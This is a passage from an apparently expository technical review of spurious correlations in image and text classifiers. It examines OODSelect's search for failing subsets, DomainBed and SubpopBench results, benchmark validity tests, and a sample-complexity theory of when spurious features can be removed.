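Researchers could also avoid the circularity by testing the conditions directly. In the two-feature example, the condition depends only on how the spurious feature changes between the training data and the new data, which they can measure without training a model. For chest tubes, they could count how often tubes appear in patients with and without collapsed lungs, both in the training images and among the patients a hospital wants the model to screen. Repeating this for a representative set of tasks would show how often correlations weaken enough to do harm, at least for the features researchers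 know to look for.

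## Failing subsets hidden by average accuracy

Counting chest tubes works only because researchers already suspect that models use them as a cue. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues looked for harm without naming a cue in advance. Their method, OODSelect, searches shifted test data for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, even when accuracy on the full set rises with in-distribution accuracy. Measuring worst-group accuracy can't reveal such a subset unless someone has already defined the groups.

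### How the search works

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 varied models on the same data, and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Test every model on every shifted example. Record the results in a matrix $Z$, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ is right about example $j$ and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Give each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and calculate each model's weighted accuracy.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until weighted accuracy falls as steadily as possible while ID accuracy rises.
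5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

Step 4 minimizes

$$\text{corr}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}),\ \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}})\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2, \qquad \text{where}\quad \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD},\,i} = \frac{\sum_j s_j Z_{ij}}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

$S$ is the subset size the researchers want, and the second term penalizes missing it. Selecting a subset requires weights of exactly 0 or 1, but there are far too many subsets to try them all, so the researchers allow values in between, which makes gradient descent possible. Most weights end up near 0 or 1 anyway.

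For step 5, the researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings, and the remaining 20% for the reported results.

The search can miss good subsets. At one Camelyon17 hospital, it reached correlations of −0.91 with 1,000 tissue patches and −0.99 with 5,000, but 0.07 with 2,500.

### Results on seven test sets

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation below about −0.3 as a falling trend. The table gives the largest subset with a falling trend for each test set. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

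| Shifted test data | Correlation, all examples | Largest falling subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
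| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray models classified whether an image showed any abnormality. They were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, from a different institution. Salaudeen and colleagues plot a correlation of −0.60 for the 55,000 images, compared with 0.86 for the full set, but report −0.46 for the same images in their detailed results. The discrepancy matters little, because a subset of 50,000 images, 70% of the total, has a correlation of −0.83.

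The researchers say that outliers don't change their conclusions. That holds for the X-rays and CivilComments. But on PACS and at hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive, so a few extreme models may produce the falling trend.

Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs of ten classes, such as bobcat, coyote and raccoon, taken by automatic cameras at four sites. The models were trained on three sites and tested on the fourth. On a selected subset of 1,000 photographs, the correlation was −0.77. The examples left out of the subset resemble the training data, with bobcats centred and in daylight, while the selected ones include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest daylight as the spurious feature. This would make sense if daylight helped to predict the species at the training sites, but a few example pictures can't establish that, and an infrared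 picture of a half-hidden animal is also simply harder to recognise.

PACS contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of subject, including dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles. The models were trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies the shift in PACS as one of style and the shift in Terra Incognita as one of camera location. This difference may explain why PACS has such a small falling subset. A sketch usually has little colour or background, so cues of that sort would mostly be missing rather than misleading.

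### A rising average with a falling part

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, describe a setting in which this can happen. Most cats in the training data are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. These usual pairings make up 90% of the familiar data but only half of the shifted data. The accuracies below for the two kinds of picture are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

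| Model | Usual setting | Unusual setting | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 60% | 69.0% | 65% |
| Medium | 82% | 56% | 79.4% | 69% |
| Strong | 94% | 52% | 89.8% | 73% |

ID and OOD accuracy rise together, although the better models do worse on every cat outdoors and dog indoors taken as a group. In general, if the falling part makes up a share $w$ of the shifted data, the average still rises as long as

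$$(1-w)\times\text{gain on the rest} \;>\; w\times\text{loss on the falling part}.$$

Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of several real datasets. When they plotted accuracy on the unusual pictures against accuracy on the usual ones, the models lay along a curve that bent more when the spurious correlation in training was stronger. The two accuracies generally rose together, but in some ranges the models that did better on the usual pictures did consistently worse on the unusual ones. This is useful support for Salaudeen and colleagues because the groups were fixed beforehand, so the losses could not have come from searching for subsets that fail.

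### Would a search always find something?

A search through tens of thousands of examples might find a falling trend by chance. Testing on separate models is a good safeguard. If the search picked images that its weaker models got right only by luck, other models would get lucky on different images, and the trend would disappear.

The separate models are not fully independent, since a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 are likely to make similar errors. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with different architecture families for the search and the test. The strength of the correlations changed, but their conclusion stayed the same.

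Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full data. This confirms that the selected examples are unusual, but it doesn't show why.

Comparing the selected examples with the most misclassified ones is meant to rule out difficulty alone as the explanation. It mostly does so for the X-rays, where the correlation is 0.08 for the 25,000 hardest images and −0.98 for the 25,000 that the search selected. *OODBench* (2026) reports similar evidence for vision-language models. The models that lost the most performance on hard examples were not consistently those that lost the most on out-of-distribution ones.

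Hard examples alone sometimes produce a negative correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues' statement that hard examples have a correlation near zero is too general. Among the 7,500 hardest X-rays, the correlation is −0.44. At hospital 5, the 2,500 hardest patches have a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with 0.26 for the 2,500 selected patches.

They also tried picking the images that looked least like the training data, as measured by a CLIP model. These subsets often had positive correlations, so an unfamiliar appearance isn't enough to make better models do worse.

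Finally, they checked whether searches for subsets of different sizes selected the same examples. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of examples two subsets share divided by the number that appear in either. They rescaled it so that random subsets score 0 and pairs in which one subset contains the other score 1. Every dataset scored above 0, so the search selects the same examples more often than chance, but it would also do so if it consistently selected mislabelled images.

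### Wrong labels and ordinary test data

Wrong labels are a serious alternative explanation. If somebody has labelled a picture of a cat "dog", a better model is more likely to answer "cat" and be marked wrong. A search for images on which better models do worse will tend to collect mislabelled pictures, and the same trend will appear in separate models.

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, looked for individual images in CINIC-10 on which accuracy falls as models improve. For models trained on CIFAR-10, overall accuracy on CINIC-10 rises almost linearly with accuracy on CIFAR-10. They tried to filter out wrong or ambiguous labels by keeping only images that a fine-tuned CLIP model classified correctly. From each of the ten classes, they then chose the 100 images on which accuracy fell most as ResNet-18 networks improved. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from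 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. The same happened with DenseNet-121, which they had not used to choose the images. So accuracy can fall on a subset even when few of its labels are wrong.

The same research also weakens the link to distribution shift, because Kaplun and colleagues found images of this kind in ordinary test sets, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. One example shows a Dalmatian with a football. Only the more accurate networks detect the ball, which leads them away from the expected answer, "Dalmatian". Learning to recognise another object that is in the picture is hardly a shortcut.

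A direct control would be to run OODSelect on familiar test data. If it found similarly large subsets with falling accuracy there, the subsets in the shifted data would provide little evidence about correlations that break. Salaudeen and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger if it found only small ones.

Pretraining also complicates the comparison. Kaplun and colleagues found that it removed almost all of the falling trends on single images, and that networks pretrained on ImageNet improved on the 1,000 selected images as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. Salaudeen and colleagues' models include both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. If the two groups differ in ID accuracy and fail on different images, the falling trend could partly reflect whether the models were pretrained. Separating ResNets from other architectures doesn't rule this out, but searching for failing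 subsets using only pretrained models would.

### Why vision-language models show the opposite trend

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the selected subsets without training them for the tasks. Among these models, those that did better on the familiar data did better on the subsets too, with correlations of 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17.

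The researchers don't take this as a sign of robustness. If the vision-language models had never trained on any of these datasets, both the "familiar" and the "shifted" data were new to them, and a high score on the familiar data doesn't mean they had learned its shortcuts. If their training data included these public datasets, both sets were familiar. In either case, the comparison doesn't test how a model performs outside the data where it learned a cue.

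The positive correlations suggest that wrong labels probably don't make up most of the selected subsets of natural photographs. If they did, better models of every kind should score lower on those subsets, but the better vision-language models scored higher.

### How much harm a large subset implies

A rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls as models get stronger, not how much it falls. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images drops from 60% for the weakest model to 50% for the strongest. If we add 9,000 images that every model classifies correctly, the drop becomes 96% to 95%, but the models stay in the same order, so the rank correlation doesn't change. A search that must return a large subset can fill it with images like these, or with images that every model gets wrong.

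All the models may therefore agree on many of the 55,000 images in the X-ray subset. The rising average also limits the loss on this subset, which by the inequality above must be less than 0.3 times the gain on the other 16,433 images. If the best models gain 40 points on those, they can lose at most 12 on the subset. By comparison, shuffling the digits in the stacked images lowered networks' accuracy by about 50 points.

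In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. This is true of accuracy over a subset as a whole. It doesn't mean that the best model is wrong about most of the patients in that subset, or that another model would be right about each of them.

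The same reasoning weakens the optimistic reading of accuracy on the line. As the X-ray subset grows from 60,000 to 70,000 images, its correlation rises from about zero to 0.85. A minority of the images can turn a flat trend into a strongly rising one, so a rising line for the full set is weak evidence that better models help most patients.

It is less clear whether the subset corresponds to a recognisable group of patients. Its share of images without any abnormality is almost the same as in the full set, at 39% against 38%. This helps rule out the explanation that weak models give every patient the same answer and so score perfectly on one class. Salaudeen and colleagues report that a category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, appears in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. The subset also differed significantly in patients' sex and race and in the presence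 of medical devices. The researchers conclude that better models did worse on patients with pleural conditions. But the subset could contain somewhat more of these patients even if better models did not do worse on them overall, and with so many images, even slight differences are statistically significant. Comparing the models' accuracy across all patients with each condition would show whether the conclusion is right.

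Salaudeen and colleagues used language and vision models to describe what set the selected natural photographs apart. The descriptions for Terra Incognita included frost, motion blur and glare. The researchers found the descriptions inconsistent, and note that many features useful to a network may have no description people would understand.

They also answer the objection that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds on average. A biased association, such as one between gender and occupation, may be common in both the training and test data, so a model that relies on it will look accurate while failing the people who don't fit. This is a good argument for reporting results by subgroup, but it changes the measure of harm from average accuracy to accuracy for the people affected. It doesn't show that the harm is large on average.

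Seven test sets also don't give a reliable estimate of how common the problem is. The search found a falling subset in all of them, so the existence of one doesn't distinguish a dataset with dangerous shortcuts from one without. The size of the subset is more informative, but it depends partly on how many neutral examples are available. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues call the rising trend "often" an artifact of averaging, but they later write in the conference abstract that it "can be" one. Their evidence supports the more cautious wording.

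### Simplicity bias or another cause

Salaudeen and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that improves ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. When a subset is chosen because models with higher ID accuracy do worse on it, whatever those models have learned fits this definition almost automatically. The feature could be a simple background, a complex pattern peculiar to one hospital, or the football beside the Dalmatian. The experiments don't identify the features or measure their complexity.

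If anything, a falling trend across models suggests that complex features are the cause, since even weak models will usually have learned the simplest cues. A simple cue could still produce the trend if better models relied on it more heavily.

OODSelect could also miss the kind of failure that planted cues produce. If every model relies on the same cue, as with the stacked images, the models won't differ in a way the search can detect. Images that break the cue would appear among the most misclassified examples, which the researchers used as a control for ordinary difficulty. On the X-rays, the 1,000 hardest images have a correlation of exactly zero, probably because every model got all of them wrong. Some may be mislabelled or impossible to read, but a shortcut shared by every model would produce the same result.

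## Whether methods that work on planted cues work on natural data

If planted cues are a good model of natural ones, a training method that beats ERM on data with a planted cue should also beat it on ordinary photographs, X-rays and text. Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods and compared many of them on both kinds of data.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods for training a model on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, so that it works on a domain it wasn't trained on. Two of its seven datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, contain altered digits. The other five (VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) contain photographs, and some also contain drawings and paintings.

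Every method used the same networks, the same random alterations to the training images and 20 random choices of settings. The researchers hid each domain in turn and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. They also compared ways of selecting among the 20 choices. The practical way uses held-out images from the training domains, while "oracle" selection uses images from the hidden domain, which nobody would have in practice.

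The table compares ERM with three of the eight other methods. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), introduced together with Colored MNIST, trains a network to use features on which the same final layer works best in every training domain. CORAL and MMD push a network's features towards similar statistics in every domain. The last two columns are averages over the five image datasets.

| Method | Colored MNIST, practical selection | Colored MNIST, oracle selection | Pictures, practical selection | Pictures, oracle selection |
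|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 58.5% | 63.8% | 65.3% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| MMD | 51.8% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 64.9% |

With oracle selection, IRM gained almost 12 points on Colored MNIST but lost two on the pictures. More than half of that loss came from DomainNet. No method beat ERM on the pictures by more than about 0.3 points under either way of choosing settings.

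Even on Colored MNIST, the gain depended on using test data to choose settings. Under practical selection, which uses held-out images from the training domains, every method scored 10% to 11% on the hidden domain with reversed colours, about what a rule that always follows colour would score. Colour helps predict the labels of those held-out images, so practical selection tends to choose networks that rely on it. Oracle selection, which uses test data, raised ERM to 30.0% on the reversed domain and IRM to 65.2%.

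Some previously reported gains probably came from comparing new methods with a weak version of ERM. On PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM scored 85.7%, while the best published method had scored 84.5%. They attribute this result to a larger network, altered training images and careful tuning, none of which targets spurious features.

### What a later re-evaluation found

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, object that DomainBed starts from networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, which may already have learned what they need for the test images. They compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave higher accuracy (67.9% against 65.5%). On the sketches in PACS, which look least like ImageNet, it gave much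 lower accuracy (45.9% against 77.1%). Scores on photographs may therefore depend more on pretraining than on the method being tested.

They then reran ten methods, starting from networks pretrained without labels. ERM came sixth with one architecture and fifth with another, and IRM stayed slightly below it. Other rankings changed a good deal. RSC, which during training switches off the features a network relies on most, rose from seventh place to second. It beat ERM by 2.2 points with one architecture but by only 0.2 with the other.

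SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, came first on the old ranking and both new ones, two to three points above ERM. It isn't designed to remove spurious features. Its consistent lead shows that a better method can score measurably higher on these datasets, so noise alone doesn't explain the other methods' weak results.

### Training a diverse set of models

The diversity penalty that Teney and colleagues used on four-block collages targets simplicity bias directly. They also tested it on PACS and on Biased Activity Recognition, a set of photographs of six activities. The training images in Biased Activity Recognition show each activity in one typical place, such as climbing on rock, and the test images show the same activities in other places, such as climbing on ice. The photographs are natural, but researchers selected them to create the correlation between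 activity and place.

| Test data | Best models without the penalty | Best models with the penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-block collages | 62.7% | 78.5% | 15.8 points |
| Biased Activity Recognition | 64.9% | 67.1% | 2.2 points |
| PACS | 82.9% | 84.2% | 1.3 points |

All of these scores come from picking the best model using test data. The collage result also used 96 networks with the penalty and 32 without it, but the gain was still 14.2 points with 32 of each.

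The gain on the collages was therefore seven to twelve times as large as on the other two datasets. This may be partly because the collages had more lost accuracy to recover. Networks averaged 83.9% accuracy when only one block was informative, so the penalty closed about three quarters of the gap to that level. Nobody knows the corresponding ceiling for the other datasets.

Results on the collages were also a poor guide to which method to use. A simpler penalty on large output scores gave no improvement on the collages, where it averaged 62.4%, but it reached 67.0% on Biased Activity Recognition, practically the same as the diversity penalty.

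Some evidence suggests that the small gain on PACS was real. Teney and colleagues used the models that did best on PACS paintings to find horses and people in photographs from VLCS. The AUC was 0.80 with the penalty and 0.75 without it, so the advantage carried over to images that were not used to choose the models.

### SubpopBench

DomainBed measures average accuracy in a new domain, which can hide gains for small groups. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for SubpopBench, which compares the worst-group accuracy of 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The table shows results for some of the datasets when the methods had no labels for the spurious attribute.

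| Dataset | ERM | Highest score of any method |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet-9 | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 66.8% |

Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates the gains, but the largest gains are too big to be luck. Two of the three largest are on data with natural correlations, so special methods can help with natural correlations as well as planted cues.

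However, these gains don't necessarily come from removing a spurious feature. Without attribute labels, methods that normally balance groups can only balance classes. On CheXpert, sampling the two classes at equal rates was enough to raise worst-group accuracy to 74.3%, nearly the whole gain. The best method on Waterbirds was last-layer retraining, which also uses held-out images for training.

Yang and colleagues also rebalanced the data separately for the last layer and for the rest of the network. They grouped the datasets by each dataset's main problem.

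| Main problem in the dataset | Gain from balancing the last layer | Gain from balancing the earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 8.1 points | −0.3 points |
| Rare class | 11.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Rare attribute | 0.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Attribute missing from training | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

Balancing the last layer helped when the network had useful features but weighted them badly. It did not help with images that had an attribute missing from the training data, such as a new kind of background. Testing methods only on Waterbirds would not reveal this limit.

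The choice of settings also mattered here. Across six datasets, stopping training when overall accuracy peaked gave worst-group scores an average of 15 points below the best available. Stopping when accuracy on the worse class peaked reduced that gap to 1.8 points and needed no attribute labels.

### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found in published SubpopBench results that the benchmarks rank methods differently. The rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. The rankings on Waterbirds and NICO++, the dataset of objects in different settings, were negatively correlated, and last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

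That reversal is less certain than it looks. In Yang and colleagues' results without attribute labels, last-layer retraining had the highest score on both datasets. Several methods also scored exactly 33.3% on NICO++ in all their runs, which suggests that its worst group has only a few test images. A ranking based on so few images can change by chance.

Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a benchmark:

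- ERM should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group scores.
- The benchmark should agree most with others in which the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they train one model with ERM and another with extra weight on small groups. They then compare how much probability each model gives to the correct labels in the worst test group:

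$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{ERM model})}.$$

$K$ is high when reweighting helps a lot and near zero when it makes little difference. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.80 for Colored MNIST, −0.01 for ImageNet-9 and −0.47 for NICO++. CelebA's natural correlation therefore had a higher $K$ than the planted ones in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. But giving small groups more weight also corrects for rare classes, which may explain much of CelebA's value.

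ImageNet-9 failed all three tests. ERM did about equally well on every group, and the methods had similar scores. MultiNLI passed the first two tests but not the third.

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset calculate its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and use the method that did best there. On five of the eight datasets they tried, this did at least as well as choosing the method with the best average, whether over all benchmarks or only the valid ones.

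Over the eight datasets, though, the recipe beat the usual practice of averaging all benchmarks by an average of only 0.3 points. Averaging only the valid benchmarks is simpler and gained 0.8 points. The recipe's worst result came from using Colored MNIST to choose a method for MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Colored MNIST was the closest match, but the method that did best on it scored 72.3% on MetaShift, while sampling all groups equally often scored 80.0%.

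They also calculated $K$ for Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Earlier researchers had found that image models do worse on non-Western regions, but $K$ was low. Methods designed for spurious correlations may therefore be unsuited to closing that gap, even if they do well on Waterbirds.

### When the cue is weak or rare

Kuang and colleagues tested methods that try to remove a spurious feature without being told what it is. Most of these methods first train an auxiliary network, which they expect to pick up the easy cue. They then train the main network with more weight on the examples that the auxiliary network gets wrong. In a method called Learning from Failure, the weight of an example is

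$$w = \frac{\ell_{\text{aux}}}{\ell_{\text{aux}} + \ell_{\text{main}}},$$

where the two terms are the networks' losses on that example. If the main network's loss is 0.5, an example with an auxiliary loss of 2 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with an auxiliary loss of 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.17.

Giving less weight to examples with low auxiliary loss works when every image carries a strong cue, because those examples are mostly ones where the cue predicts the correct label. When the cue is rare, the auxiliary network learns the core feature from the many images without the cue. Its loss on those images falls, so the main network gives little weight to the images it could best learn the core feature from.

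Kuang and colleagues' remedy, Debias in Destruction, damages the core feature of each input before it reaches the auxiliary network. For objects, they cut the image into patches and shuffle them, which destroys the shape but leaves colour and texture. For text, they shuffle the words. The auxiliary network can then learn little except the cue, so examples without the cue keep a high weight.

The table adds results for Learning from Failure, with and without the remedy, to the ERM results on Kuang and colleagues' coloured digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 objects. The scores are for images with a misleading cue, except in the last row, which gives average accuracy.

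| Cue in training | Digits: ERM | Digits: Learning from Failure | Digits: with the remedy | Objects: ERM | Objects: Learning from Failure | Objects: with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | 48.5% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 37.1% |
| Strong but rare | 85.2% | 58.0% | 90.6% | 55.9% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Weak | 91.1% | 68.4% | 91.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 62.0% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |

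Learning from Failure beat ERM by 17 points on the digits when the cue was strong and common, but did worse than ERM by 23 to 27 points otherwise. The three other methods that Kuang and colleagues tested this way also did worse than ERM whenever the cue was weak, rare or absent. Choosing a method based on the first row and applying it to data like those in the other rows would do more harm than the cue itself.

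The remedy helps mainly by repairing this damage. Of the six cases with a weak, rare or absent cue, it clearly beat ERM in only one, the digits with a strong but rare cue. On objects without any cue, it still lost more than 10 points. It also requires knowing what kind of feature is core. Shuffling patches would probably work less well for a task that depends on texture, such as recognising tumour tissue.

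Kuang and colleagues tested the remedy on natural correlations by adding it to a method that trains a network once, finds its mistakes, and trains again with extra weight on them. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 45.6% with ERM, 73.1% with the method alone and 81.6% with the remedy added. On CivilComments the figures were 50.9%, 59.5% and 65.9%. On MultiNLI they were 76.4%, 73.0% and 75.7%, so ERM did best. While worst-group accuracy rose on CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.8% with ERM to 86.9%.

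### Why a colour is easier to remove than a style

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods succeed on some datasets and not on others. The theory assumes that the inputs have $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are core and the rest spurious. The data come from several environments, which DomainBed calls domains, and $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious features' relation to the label changes between environments.

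For a linear model with bell-curve noise, the total number of examples needed to find the core features is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{\gamma^2}.$$

The numerator grows with the number of spurious dimensions because the learner has more directions to rule out. The denominator depends on how visibly the spurious features shift, and halving the shift quadruples the number of examples the learner needs.

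Suppose there are ten core dimensions. If colour is the only spurious dimension, $k(d-k)$ is 10. If the spurious part is a drawing style that takes 1,000 dimensions to describe, $k(d-k)$ is 10,000, so the learner needs 1,000 times as many examples as it does for colour. If the style also shifts only a quarter as much as colour does, the learner needs 16,000 times as many.

The number of environments also matters, because a method can detect a spurious direction only if its relation to the label differs between environments. Zhou and colleagues' general condition for finding the core features therefore requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. Two environments satisfy this condition for colour, but 1,000 spurious dimensions would require 1,001. PACS has four domains and DomainNet has six, and one is always held out for testing. The condition is sufficient but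 not necessary, so fewer environments might be enough if the spurious features vary in a simple pattern.

Zhou and colleagues use this theory to interpret earlier results. Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have spurious signals with few dimensions and strong shifts, so fairly simple methods can separate them from the core features. Shifts like those in DomainBed are subtler and have many more dimensions. This is a plausible account of why IRM helped so much on Colored MNIST and not at all on DomainBed's picture datasets, but they didn't test the account on those datasets.

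Their own experiments support the theory only loosely. The theory implies that no method can use training environments to identify the core features if those environments don't differ. But when the environments of Colored MNIST didn't differ, IRM's worst-group accuracy was still 61%, against 54% for ERM. On Waterbirds, they compared a strong background correlation with none. Even ERM improved from 68% to 84% without the correlation, because there was less bias to learn.

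### Whether natural benchmarks test the methods at all

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that most standard benchmarks contain no harmful shift. If they are right, the methods had nothing to correct, which could also explain their weak results on natural data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's own description of DomainBed partly supports it. They note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, a new domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. They also ask whether these are the right datasets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label some. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. ImageNet-9's failure on Bell and colleagues' tests is further evidence for it.

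But this can't be the whole explanation. On Terra Incognita, where a new camera site should make cues tied to the old backgrounds unreliable, ERM scored 52.7% with oracle selection and the best method scored 53.1%. Kuang and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence, because their test images include a cue known to be misleading. On the digits, a strong but rare cue lowered ERM's accuracy by about nine points, which left room for improvement, but Learning from Failure made accuracy much worse.

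Even if natural benchmarks lack harmful cues, IRM and similar methods may still be useful on other natural data. But their success on Colored MNIST doesn't show that they will be, because colour is unusually easy to isolate. A method's failure is also weak evidence that a bias is harmless. Under Zhou and colleagues' theory, a spurious feature with many dimensions could greatly reduce a network's accuracy and still be too hard for any of these methods to remove.
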